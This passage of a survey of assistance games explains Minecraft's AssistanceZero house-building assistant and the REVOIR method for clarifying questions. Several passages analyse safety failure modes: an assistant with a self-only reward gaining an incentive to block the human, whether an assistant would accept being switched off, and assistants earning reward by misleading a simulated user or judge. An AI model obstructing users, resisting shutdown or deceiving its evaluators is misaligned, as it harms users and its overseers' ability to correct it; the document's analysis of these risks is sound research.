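| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paperclips and staples, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Any θ from 0 to 1 | Number of each item, and the round | 3; 3 | Algebra |
| Block building, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | 2 shapes | One half-built structure | 2; 2 | One round of best responses |
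| Fruit collecting, Woodward and colleagues | 2 classes of object | 5 × 5 grid with 10 objects | 5; 5 | Deep recurrent Q-learning |
| Cooking, Malik and colleagues | 2 to 6 recipes | Amounts of 2 ingredients | 3; 3 | Exact value iteration |
| Larger cooking games, Malik and colleagues | 2 recipes | Amounts of up to 7 ingredients | 8; 8 | POMCP |
| Gems and keys, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | 4 gems | Grid with locked doors and keys | Moving, handling keys, opening doors | Bayes' rule and QMDP |
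| Opening doors, Fern and colleagues | A few resources, such as wood or gold | 245 | 9; 5 | QMDP with rollouts |
| Kitchen, Fern and colleagues | 8 recipes | Places and condition of 6 ingredients, shelf doors, past actions | Fetching, mixing, heating and similar | QMDP with rollouts |
| Folder prediction, Fern and colleagues | 226 folders | About 1.3 billion | Opening a folder; 5.6 million sets of suggestions | QMDP with rollouts |

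Approximate solvers can handle very many world states if there are few goals. The longest list of goals in the table has 226, and the assistant that used it only had to suggest folders.

Hardness proofs concern the worst game in a class, so a particular game can be much easier. The proof by Fern and colleagues requires a human whose actions reveal nothing, and the coverage argument requires fewer signals than goals. If the human has a free signal for every goal, she can name the one she wants, and the assistant only has to find the best reply to each signal. The paperclip game has infinitely many goals, but its reward is linear in θ, so the assistant needs only the average θ under its belief.

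A game can also be easy by these standards and still be too large to solve exactly. Efficient algorithms in this literature take time that grows polynomially with the number of goals, which is fine for a thousand recipes. But if the goal is a design with 100 positions, each of which can hold any of ten kinds of block, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible goals, and the assistant can't write down its prior as a list. What the human wants in one corner is evidence about what she wants in the next, but solvers that go through goals one at a time can't use this structure. This is why Laidlaw and colleagues used learning to find an approximate solution for their Minecraft game.

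## A house-building game in Minecraft, solved approximately

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted an assistant that could help with goals nobody had listed in advance. In their Minecraft Building Assistance Game, an assistant helps a person build a house whose design only the person can see. They trained it with a new algorithm, AssistanceZero. The assistant learns from practice games to guess which blocks belong where, and it plans with those guesses instead of going through the possible houses one by one. Real players needed fewer actions with its help, but the assistant couldn't ask questions in words, and the game had no off switch for it to accept or resist.

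### Building from a hidden blueprint

The game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the human sees a transparent blueprint of the house laid over the world. At each step, both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. With 1,100 positions and ten block types (including air), there are about 12,000 actions for placing and breaking blocks. The researchers' figure of over 20,000 actions seems to include handing a block to the other player, which matters only in a version with limited supplies. They gave both players unlimited blocks, so the assistant couldn't help just by fetching materials. Players can't reach very far, so usually only a small share of the actions is possible.

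The goal θ is the finished house. The houses come from an earlier project that asked people to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger ones to fit the grid and set some houses aside for testing. The reward depends on the edit distance d, which is the smallest number of placing and breaking actions that would turn the current grid into the house:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

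Here s is the grid before both players act and s′ is the grid afterwards. A correct block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, whoever placed it.

Without discounting, these rewards would add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. It wouldn't matter who placed each block, or whether somebody had put a wrong one there first and removed it. The human's effort isn't part of the reward either. The assistant has a reason to help because the house may otherwise be unfinished when time runs out, and because the discount factor of 0.95 makes early points worth more. A point ten steps away counts for 0.60 and one 100 steps away for only 0.006, which makes the assistant short-sighted in a game that can last 1,500 steps.

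Some kinds of help require little knowledge of the house. Once the human has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing what will be built on top, much as the robot in the pie example can make the crust before it knows the filling. To add decorations, the assistant needs much more specific information.

### Why trial and error taught the assistant to do nothing

The researchers first tried PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning method. The assistant plays many games, and PPO raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. A fixed computer model that imitated people played the human, so the task was to find a best response to that model.

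The trained assistant did not help. The simulated human completed 71% of an unfamiliar house alone, using 200 placing and breaking actions, and 72% with the assistant, using 203.

At the start of training, the assistant acts more or less at random, and most of the blocks it places are wrong. It soon learns that placing and breaking blocks loses points, while doing nothing doesn't. Once it stops placing blocks, it rarely sees a correct placement.

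The reward signal is noisy even for an assistant with a fair idea of the house. Suppose a block has a 60% chance of being right. Placing it earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and it takes about 100 attempts to tell that average apart from zero. PPO also scores an action by the rewards that follow it, including those from the human's blocks, which the assistant barely controls. If this triples the standard deviation, it takes about 900 attempts. Laidlaw and colleagues believe PPO failed because it had to learn from this noisy signal what the house looks like and, at the same time, what to do about it.

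They tried to reduce the noise by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and then by adding a training signal that favoured the right type of block. Both changes helped a little:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
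| The same, rewarded only for its own blocks | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with the block-type signal | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own actions no longer solves the assistance game, and that this could be dangerous. Suppose 100 blocks are missing and the human would place 70 of them. The shared reward totals 100 whoever places them. An assistant rewarded only for its own blocks gets 30 if it lets her work and up to 100 if it stops her, for example by standing in her way. The researchers report no case of this, but the best PPO result in the table comes from an assistant with that incentive. The best PPO assistant in the table with the true shared reward built 2.2% of the house.

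### Guessing the house and planning with the guess

AssistanceZero separates prediction from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess better than any human by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. AlphaZero can search because the rules determine the result of each move and who wins. In an assistance game, the next state also depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a goal the assistant can't see.

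The network in AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict both. It takes in the history of the game so far and has four outputs:

- the *policy* output gives a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- the *value* output estimates the reward still to come;
- the *goal* output gives, for every position in the grid, the probability of each block type in the finished house;
- the *human action* output gives the probability of each action the human might take next.

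To choose an action, the assistant runs a tree search made up of many short simulations. Each one works as follows:

1. The search picks the assistant action a with the highest score, Q(a) + π(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)). Q(a) is the average result of a in earlier simulations, and π(a) is its probability under the policy output. N is the number of earlier choices at this point, and N(a) is how many of them were a. The second term favours actions that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried.
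2. It draws a human action from the human action output.
3. It works out the new grid and uses the goal output to estimate the reward.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't visited before. There it runs the network and uses the value output as an estimate of everything that would follow.
5. It updates the average results of all the actions along the way.

The assistant then favours the action that the search chose most often.

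Suppose the goal output gives a 70% probability that a position will hold stone and a 30% probability that it will stay empty. Placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the assistant has a reason to do it. At 40%, placing stone is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so even without a programmed rule for holding back, the assistant does better to leave the position alone until it has seen more.

The search also avoids the QMDP approximation's mistaken assumption that the assistant will know the goal from the next step on. After each simulated human action, AssistanceZero runs the network on the longer history and gets a new belief, so in principle it can estimate how much watching the human for a moment would reduce its uncertainty about the goal. But it can't look far ahead, because Laidlaw and colleagues used 100 simulations per action in training and only 20 in their evaluations, about as many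 as one older graphics card could run in real time.

The training program knows the true house, so it can correct all four outputs afterward. It adjusts the policy output to match the search's choices and the value output to match the rewards that followed. The goal output learns to give higher probability to the blocks in the true house, and the human action output learns to do the same for the actions the human took. The goal output tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so training also penalizes it for moving far from its earlier predictions. In a test of the separate parts, the full assistant built 25% of the house, compared with 18% without the penalty and nothing without a memory.

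In the main test, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training and let the policy output choose every action. So the search seems to matter mainly during training, when it gives the policy output a clearer target than the noisy rewards do. PPO didn't do better when the researchers also trained its network to predict the goal, so predicting the house isn't enough by itself.

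AssistanceZero's win can't be explained by extra computing during play, because it was also tested with search turned off, but it still used more computing in training. Its published settings come to about 8.2 million steps of play with up to 100 simulations per step, compared with 4.9 million steps and no simulations for PPO. A longer PPO run might have narrowed the gap, although the assistants that had learned to do nothing showed little sign of improving.

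### A simulated builder made from 18 recordings

AssistanceZero finds a best response to whatever human model its designers choose. To get data for such a model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games in which five people built houses. In half of them the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the blueprint. The two players could watch each other but had no other way to communicate.

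The researchers compared eight human models. Two learned to build efficiently by reinforcement learning, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero, without using the recordings. Three imitated the recordings through behaviour cloning, one using the games with a helper, one using the games without a helper, and one using both. The last three, called piKL models, each combined one of the imitation models with a search that knew the blueprint.

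The table shows four of the eight, with the probability that each model typically gave to the action a person really took when building alone. (The figures are geometric means, calculated from the published prediction errors.)

| Builder | Probability given to the real action | House finished after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 0.0005% | 96% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 0.1% | 97% | 100% |
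| Imitation, all recordings | 15% | 17% | 41% |
| Imitation with search, all recordings | 14% | 44% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% |

The PPO model predicted people's actions worse than a random guess among all 20,000 actions. It was trained to build fast, with some Boltzmann-style randomness, and it gave high probability to efficient moves that people often didn't make. The imitation models predicted single actions well but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that small errors add up, because one odd move takes the model into a situation that is rare in the recordings, where its next move is likely to be even odder.

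Adding a search corrects this drift, because the search uses the blueprint to guide the model back to useful work. One setting controls how closely the model follows the imitation. At one value, the model built faster than people but predicted them less well. At another, it predicted them slightly better but built too slowly. The researchers chose a value in between, at which the model built at nearly human speed.

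They also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. This agrees with Carroll and colleagues' finding in *Overcooked* that agents that expected an ideal partner played badly with people.

Eighteen games are very little data, so the researchers swapped block types at random, which let a recording of a stone house also serve as an example of a wooden one. This raised the typical probability that the imitation model gave to the person's real action from 9% to 15%. Giving the model a memory raised it from 12% to 15%, perhaps because people differ in skill and a model with a memory can estimate a person's skill from their earlier moves. The standard definition of the human's policy can't account for this, since it depends only on the current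 state and the goal.

The piKL model plans as if the other player will do nothing, so its planning gives no weight to what a block would teach the assistant. Any teaching in its behaviour must be copied from the nine games with a helper. In the terms used for the block-stacking game, the assistant is closer to a literal assistant with a realistic human model, although Laidlaw and colleagues describe it as understanding "pragmatic communication". The experiments don't show whether it would respond better to a person who was deliberately teaching it.

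### The study with people

A year before the conference paper, Laidlaw et al. (2024), in *Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, had reported that the assistant helped simulated humans. The 2025 paper added a study with 16 participants. Each had a different house from the test set and built it five times, first alone for practice and then under four conditions in varying order:

- without an assistant;
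- with the AssistanceZero assistant;
- with an assistant trained by imitation;
- with an expert human player who couldn't see the blueprint.

The researchers didn't tell participants which assistant they were playing with, or even that the assistants differed.

Participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The 90% confidence intervals extended about 0.3 to 0.5 points on either side, so the lead over the imitation-trained assistant is clear even with 16 people. Participants also needed significantly fewer placing and breaking actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). The evidence for this reduction is weaker than the evidence from the ratings, since a one-sided test is easier to pass.

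A human model based on five people was good enough to help 16 others with unfamiliar houses, which is encouraging. But the participants had a blueprint in front of them, so they knew exactly what they wanted. People are harder to model in tasks where they change their minds or discover halfway through what they like.

The imitation-trained assistant was the researchers' equivalent of today's language model assistants. They first trained a network to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 games by the simulated builder, with the blueprint removed, which corresponds to pretraining. They then trained it further to copy the expert helper from the recorded games, which corresponds to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage before RLHF. After trying 540 combinations of training settings, they had an assistant that built about 3% of the house with the piKL builder. The AssistanceZero assistant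 built 26% with the same builder and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179.

AssistanceZero had a training advantage in that comparison. The imitation-trained assistant had only nine recordings of an expert helper to copy, while AssistanceZero practised for millions of steps with the true house available to correct it. The result shows that solving the game works much better than copying a handful of demonstrations. It is unknown how the two would compare if there were thousands of demonstrations.

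The study had no RLHF baseline, although the paper presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that raters would have had to compare single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movement, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The second is that in language models, SFT alone often comes close to RLHF. The first reason is fair for single actions, but raters could have compared longer clips, in which it is easier to see whether an assistant is getting in the way. The second is weak here because the SFT assistant was nearly useless, and further training on people's ratings might have improved it a lot. The study therefore does not show whether an assistance game produces a better assistant than RLHF.

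### Why 10⁴⁰⁰ houses are easier than they sound

The most quoted difference between this game and the earlier ones is the number of possible houses. A house can fill up to 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 positions, and ten free choices for each would give 10⁵⁷⁶ houses, so the quoted number isn't exaggerated as a count of arrangements.

However, if all these arrangements were equally likely, no assistant could help much. Three finished walls would give no information about the fourth, and the human would have to place or specify every block herself. The assistant can help because real houses are regular. Walls tend to be straight, made of one material and equal in height, and a roof that starts on one side usually continues on the other. Learning these regularities is the hard part of the task, and the number of arrangements doesn't measure that difficulty.

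AssistanceZero also avoids holding a belief over 10⁴⁰⁰ houses by predicting each position of the goal separately, which takes 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 numbers. These predictions are enough for the reward in this game. The edit distance is a sum over positions, so the expected reward for a block depends only on the probabilities at its own position. Similarly, the paperclip game was easy because its assistant needed only the average value of θ.

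Separate predictions lose information about which blocks go together. Suppose the next 20 blocks of a wall will be either all stone or all wood, with equal probability, and each right block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1. The goal output gives each block a 50% chance of being stone. Building the wall in stone would be worth either 20 or −20, so letting a human who knows the answer approve or reject the plan is worth 10 on average. An assistant that treated the 20 predictions as independent would be fairly sure that roughly half the blocks would be right, so it would value her decision at only about 1.8. It would therefore underestimate how much it could learn from her.

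This didn't cause trouble in Minecraft, because nobody approves whole walls and the network revises all its predictions together after every action. If the human places one wooden block, the estimate for the rest of the wall can change immediately. But an assistant with an off switch, or with a goal whose parts are worthless unless they fit together, such as a computer program, would need a belief that keeps track of these connections.

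The result is still nontrivial, because AssistanceZero helped to build houses it had never seen, which solvers that go through a fixed list of goals can't do. An exact solver could in principle have listed the finite collection of houses used in the training games, but that list would have been useless for the test houses.

### A broken block is not an off switch

The assistant's most striking behaviour in the study is how it responds to corrections. In one video published by Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too high. The human breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helps her remove the others. Several participants praised this ability. The evidence is qualitative, though, and the researchers don't report how often the assistant understood or misread a correction.

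Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the top row belongs to the house. Breaking one of those blocks then has an expected value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the human breaks one herself, the network's confidence in the rest of the row might fall to 10%, because walls in the houses it trained on mostly had level tops. Breaking another block now has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the assistant joins in.

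The small games predict this behaviour, and it also appears with an approximate solver and real users. But the assistant has an incentive to accept this kind of correction, because it keeps working and earns points by undoing its mistake. Being switched off would stop it from earning any more points. In the off-switch game, an assistant accepts being switched off only if the human's decision is likely to be better than its own. The Minecraft game has no action that stops the assistant, so the experiments don't show whether it would accept being switched off.

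Adding a switch to the game would not be enough to find out, because the 18 recordings contain no examples of anyone pressing one. The network's predictions about a human who reaches for the switch would depend entirely on how the designers programmed the simulated builder to use it. If that builder occasionally pressed the switch at random, the assistant would learn that a press means nothing.

Mistakes also do little lasting harm in this game. Placing a wrong block loses 1 point, and removing it restores the point. With the discount, a wrong block removed ten steps later loses only 0.4 in total. The assistant therefore has little reason to be cautious and can place a block once it is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong. In the small games, by contrast, the case for deference rests on harm that nobody can undo.

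The players couldn't exchange words either. This was a choice, since other Minecraft projects include language. Facebook AI's *CraftAssist, a platform for collaborative AI bots in Minecraft* (2019) describes the project that the houses came from, in which assistants could chat with players in text. In the building task used by *BAP v2* (2025), one player sees the target structure and guides the other entirely through text chat. The researchers had 509 of these dialogues between people. The *BAP v2* task is to follow instructions for a single turn, so it doesn't test when an assistant should ask a question.

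An assistant that can't speak can still use an action as a kind of question, as the one in the L-shaped corridor did when it moved into its partner's view. In Minecraft, it could place a single stone block and watch whether the human leaves it there. If the block has a 50% chance of being right, the expected immediate reward for placing it is zero, but the assistant could learn from her reaction which material to use for a whole wall. AssistanceZero's search could in principle find such a move, though with 20 simulations and a steep discount it would rarely look far enough ahead. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't measure whether the assistant ever did this.

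Another difficulty in drawing conclusions about safety from this assistant is that the off-switch theorem is about an assistant that calculates its best action from an explicit belief, which AssistanceZero does only approximately, and only when the search is on. With the search off, the policy output chooses the action directly, without using the goal output. It helps just as well, but only because it has learned to copy the search in the situations it met during training. In a situation that never came up in training, such as an attempt to shut it down, there is no guarantee that it would act as the calculation recommends.

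### Follow-up work since 2025

No independent group seems to have published a replication of the study by October 2026, and there is little detailed criticism of it. The most direct follow-up came from Gensyn, a company that builds a decentralized network for machine learning. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a Minecraft assistant that uses the AssistanceZero setup and starts with only a basic knowledge of the game's commands. After each session, the program retrains the assistant on a recording of the user's play. Gensyn claims that this approach scales better than RLHF because people produce the data just by playing, but the announcement gives no measurements of how much the assistant helps. Gensyn has since discontinued the project, according to *BlockAssist (Paused)*. The package with the AssistanceZero code had its last release in October 2025 (PyPI, 2025).

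*MindZero* (2026) tests part of the same idea in a smaller setting, a grid world where a helper watches another player and has to infer which two coloured blocks that player wants to put together. The helper isn't given a list of answers to choose from, and it has to update its guesses at every step. If it commits too early to the wrong goal, it loses time. The trade-off is the same as in the house-building game, but a goal of two blocks is far simpler than a house.

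*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) objects to the whole setup because real goals often change during a conversation and don't come from a set that anyone could define beforehand. The Minecraft game avoids this problem because the goal is a blueprint that is fixed before building starts.

Other researchers have stopped trying to infer the goal. Shallow Review's overview of the field, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, lists five outputs. One is AssistanceZero, and two of the others propose ways to help people without working out what they want. One of these two is *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), which shares an author, Anca Dragan, with the Minecraft paper. Its assistant completes the parts of a text or program that are easy to predict and leaves the important choices to the human. The nearest equivalent in Minecraft is the pretrained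 network before fine-tuning, which acted only when it was confident about the human's next move and built about 2% of the house. Routine code may be much more predictable than a player's next block, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method works for programmers. In Minecraft, though, most of the useful help came from blocks that the assistant could predict only by inferring the design of the whole house.

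## Assistants that work in natural language

The Minecraft assistant couldn't ask its user what she wanted, because the players had no way to exchange words. An assistant built on a language model can ask about anything, but its solver has no grid of positions to assign probabilities to, and no program can count how much of the task is done. Several groups have worked around these problems and measured how well such assistants ask questions. Those measurements don't show whether the assistants would defer to a user who wanted them to stop.

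### What changes when goals are sentences

Someone who asks for breakfast may want an omelette, no dairy and the drinks served first, and could word each of these wishes in countless ways. No solver can go through every possible sentence the way CLIPS went through its 12 household goals. AssistanceZero predicted each block of the house separately, but most requests don't divide into parts so neatly.

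Bayes' rule also requires the probability that a person with a given goal would have written these exact words. A language model can estimate this probability, and CLIPS used one to do so. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that these estimates often depend on typos and the length of the text, which have nothing to do with the goal. If a misspelled word is five times as probable under one goal as under another, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of the first goal by five, as it would for real evidence.

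The reward is also harder to calculate. In Minecraft, a program could calculate it by comparing two grids. Deciding whether a paragraph answers the question a user had in mind takes judgement, so researchers use another language model as the judge, and its mistakes become part of the reward. In one test by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the judge gave reference answers 0.995 out of 1 when they were copied word for word, but only about 0.62 when models that could see them put them in their own words.

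### A proposal for training language models

Laidlaw and colleagues end their Minecraft paper with a sketch of how to train a language model in an assistance game, as a replacement for RLHF:

- the moves are chat messages, and the state is the conversation so far;
- the goal is a written description of a task, which comes from a large collection and which only the human player sees;
- the human player is a language model that acts as a person with that task, perhaps after further training on real chats;
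- when the human player ends the conversation, another language model reads the task description and judges whether the assistant completed the task.

For a programming assistant, the goal could instead be a set of tests that the code has to pass.

Because the reward comes at the end of the conversation, asking a question can increase it, especially when the task is too complex to describe in one or two messages. Laidlaw and colleagues also expect less deception, because the judge knows what the task was and would still give a bad score to an assistant that fooled the simulated user. In the programming version, some tests could be hidden from the user, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs she wouldn't notice.

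The argument about deception depends on the judge's accuracy. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a judge as capable as the assistant, but training rewards whatever the judge accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. A written task description also fixes the user's goal before the conversation begins, so the simulation leaves out users who discover what they like during the conversation.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a version of this recipe that explicitly treats the training as an assistance game, although several groups have built most of its parts. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) comes close. A language model writes an intent for each conversation, a simulated user with that intent talks to the assistant, and reinforcement learning improves the assistant over many turns. Either the simulated user or a separate judge that reads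 the conversation rewards the assistant at each turn. Rewards from the simulated user produced better assistants with much less computation. However, an assistant can earn a high reward by misleading the simulated user, which is the problem that Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The choice of simulated user probably matters a lot, as it did in Minecraft and *Overcooked*. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) claims to be the first systematic study of how this choice affects a trained assistant's work with people. It notes that assistant training has consistently used role-playing language models, even as more realistic simulators have become available.

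### A question has to be worth more than acting

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published their method, REVOIR, in September 2026. It defines an explicit assistance game with messages as moves, fixes a model of the user, and looks for a best response. But it trains nothing. Whenever the assistant has to choose between asking and acting, an existing language model carries out each part of the calculation:

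1. It reads the conversation and writes down a few possible intents, five in the question-answering test. From the second turn on, it can keep, revise or drop the earlier ones.
2. It scores each intent from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. A program rescales the scores so that they add up to 1 and treats them as the assistant's belief.
3. It drafts an answer the assistant could give now, and five questions the assistant could ask instead.
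4. For each question, it plays a user with each of the intents in turn and writes her reply. It then updates the belief and drafts a new answer.
5. It scores all the answers against the intents. The program averages the scores and subtracts the costs.

The assistant asks the best question only if this value is higher than the value of acting immediately. This is the same value-of-information calculation as earlier, but a language model supplies the goals, replies and rewards.

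Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a 1947 film remade in 1994. The model scores the original at 6 and the remake at 4, so their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Naming one actor is worth 1 if she meant that version and 0 otherwise, so answering immediately with the actor from the original has an expected value of 0.6. If a clarifying question and her reply together reduce the value by 0.1, asking which version she means is worth 0.9, so the assistant asks.

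That changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. Suppose a correction lowers the reward by 0.1, as a question does. The first answer is right with probability 0.6. Otherwise, the user corrects the assistant and gets the right answer next. Answering at once is now worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. The assistant no longer asks, because a question always lowers the reward, while a correction lowers it only when the first answer is wrong.

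This depends on the wrong answer being harmless. If the wrong answer did damage worth more than 0.15, asking would be better again. Naming the wrong actor does no such damage, but deleting the wrong files might.

### Where REVOIR takes shortcuts

The assistant looks only one step ahead, assuming that it will act right after the reply, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose it would choose a different restaurant only if it were more than 60% sure that a guest is both vegetarian and allergic to nuts. If the two are independent and each has a 50% probability, one answer can raise the probability of both from 25% to at most 50%. Neither question therefore has any value by itself, even though the two answers together could raise the probability to 100%.

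The short list of intents is less restrictive than the fixed lists in the small games because it can change. If the user says she meant a stage version, the model can add that intent on the next turn. But all the simulated replies come from users whose intents are already on the list, so the assistant can't calculate how much it might gain from hearing something it hadn't thought of.

The weights aren't true probabilities either. If one of the five intents scores 10 and the others score 1 each, the first gets a weight of 10/14, or 71%, even if the conversation has almost ruled out the others. In this version, the model rescores the whole conversation each turn, so evidence doesn't multiply as it does under Bayes' rule. This shortcut could make the assistant ask too often, while a scorer that gave 0 to every intent but one would make it stop asking too early.

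Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that free information can't lower the expected reward if the assistant chooses from the same set of answers before and after hearing it. In practice, the language model drafts new answers after each reply, and these may be poor. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each draft has an 80% chance of being within 0.05 of the best possible answer. With one draft, the expected loss can be as large as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24, so only a question worth more than that is guaranteed to help. With five drafts, the maximum expected loss falls to about 0.05. The assistant in the question-answering test used one draft.

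During planning, the scorer also has no true answer to compare a draft's facts with. It checks whether the draft addresses the supposed intent, so asking questions can help the assistant find out what the user means, but a fluent false answer may still score well.

### Results on ambiguous questions

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions with notes on what each could mean. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user. Its instructions differed from those of the simulated user inside REVOIR, so the assistant's model of the user wasn't an exact copy of the user it was helping.

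The table gives results with Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model tested. ReAct is a common prompting method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action, without an explicit belief or costs. REIGN is a version of REVOIR that assigns value to any reduction in uncertainty, even one that wouldn't improve the answer.

| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Correctness | Questions and corrections, if the user can correct | Correctness |
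| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering directly | 0 | 0.49 | – | – |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Asking until the belief is concentrated | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| REIGN, small word budget | 2.0 | 0.53 | 3.6 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR, small word budget | 1.9 | 0.54 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR, large word budget | 5.6 | 0.55 | 3.9 | 0.56 |
| Rephrasing the correct answer | 0 | 0.62 | – | – |

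Answering directly scored only about 0.12 below rephrasing the correct answer, so the gains are larger than they look. REVOIR with the large budget closed nearly half of that gap when the first answer was final. Its main advantage with this model was that it matched ReAct's correctness, approximately, with half as many questions. Drawing 20 ReAct samples and choosing among them scored 0.56, the best of any interactive method, but used more than three times as much text as any REVOIR setting. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR answered more accurately than every version of ReAct when the first answer was final.

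REVOIR was also the only method that asked fewer questions when the user could make corrections. With the large budget, the average number of questions fell from 5.6 to 2.6, and the user made 1.3 corrections. With the smallest budget, though, corrections slightly outnumbered the questions saved, so the total of questions and corrections rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning could replace an explicit calculation, by running GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, the model asked very few questions, and its answers didn't improve consistently. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar trend. The researchers suggest that these models use the extra reasoning to improve their answers, not to check whether they have understood the question. All three are small, cheap models, so larger reasoning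 models may behave differently.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it answered directly, with some reasoning, than with any of the interactive methods. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the film. The list covered the user's intent without a question, and the judge didn't subtract anything for length. A list may well be the best reply to a request for a quick fact, but it can't replace asking when the assistant has to carry out an action and can do so only one way.

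Nine people checked the simulated user by reading recorded conversations, but no real user talked to the assistant. The nine agreed with the simulated user on whether an answer was good enough in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have rejected only 8 of the 18 answers it rejected, so it probably asks for more corrections than a real user would. In a second comparison, the judge agreed with people in 41 of the 57 cases where they preferred one of two answers.

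The researchers also tested a less cooperative user, who said things like "Just go with your best guess" in a fifth of her replies. REVOIR's internal user model didn't account for such replies, but REVOIR still gave the most correct answers when the first answer was final. This misspecification is mild, because an unhelpful reply gives the assistant no false evidence about what the user wants.

### Cooking to someone's preferences

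The second test was ADAPT, a simulated household with more than 230 objects. The assistant has to prepare a meal for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of preferences that the result satisfies.

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
| --- | --- |
| REVOIR with examples, users from the examples | 58.8% |
| REVOIR with examples, new users | 56.0% |
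| REVOIR without examples, users from the first group | 51.5% |
| REVOIR without examples, new users | 49.5% |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask questions | about 44% |

With examples, REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned policy and did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. Without examples, it roughly matched the always-asking assistant with one eleventh of the questions. The comparison with the fine-tuned policy is fairest for new users, because the examples include the first group's preferences. For new users, REVOIR leads by about 13 points with examples (the 44% is rounded) and by about 6 without. The figures for the fine-tuned policy come from an earlier paper, and REVOIR played a slightly different version of the task.

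In that version, the assistant asks all its questions before it starts cooking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider this a handicap, since the other methods could mix questions with actions. Asking everything first also makes the assistant a reward learner in Shah and colleagues' sense, so it couldn't make a pie crust first and ask about the filling later.

Under REVOIR's rule, a question was worth asking if it would raise the expected score by more than about 0.05 of a percentage point, a very low threshold. So the assistant stopped asking when its own simulations showed practically no further gain from another question, even though more than 40% of the preferences remained unsatisfied. Poor planning may explain some of these failures, but others could involve preferences the assistant never considered asking about.

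Without examples, REVOIR did much better when it kept a separate belief about each preference than when it weighed complete sets of preferences. AssistanceZero similarly makes a separate prediction for each block. Separate beliefs work for REVOIR because someone's choice of milk is little help in predicting when she wants her drinks, and because the score simply counts preferences.

### How often ordinary models find the task

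REVOIR was designed for asking questions. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, July 2026) measured how well language models ask questions without a method like REVOIR. The paper describes the problem as a POMDP, with the user's task as the hidden state, but the assistants it tested don't solve the POMDP explicitly.

Each test starts from a fully specified task in shopping, professional work or programming. A language model rewrites the task as a vague request. For example, a simulated user who wants a toy excavator truck for a small child starts with "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant can talk to the user for up to 15 turns and decides when to stop asking and start the task. After each turn, in a separate thread, it ranks 15 candidate tasks, one of which is correct. It never sees the candidates during the conversation, so it can't use them to come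 up with questions.

The researchers tested 14 models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. For the vaguest requests, the models ranked the correct task first an average of 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in programming. Random guessing would be right 7% of the time. Every model scored between 81% and 88% on the same kind of shopping task when it was told what the user wanted, so the low shopping score wasn't due to a lack of skill.

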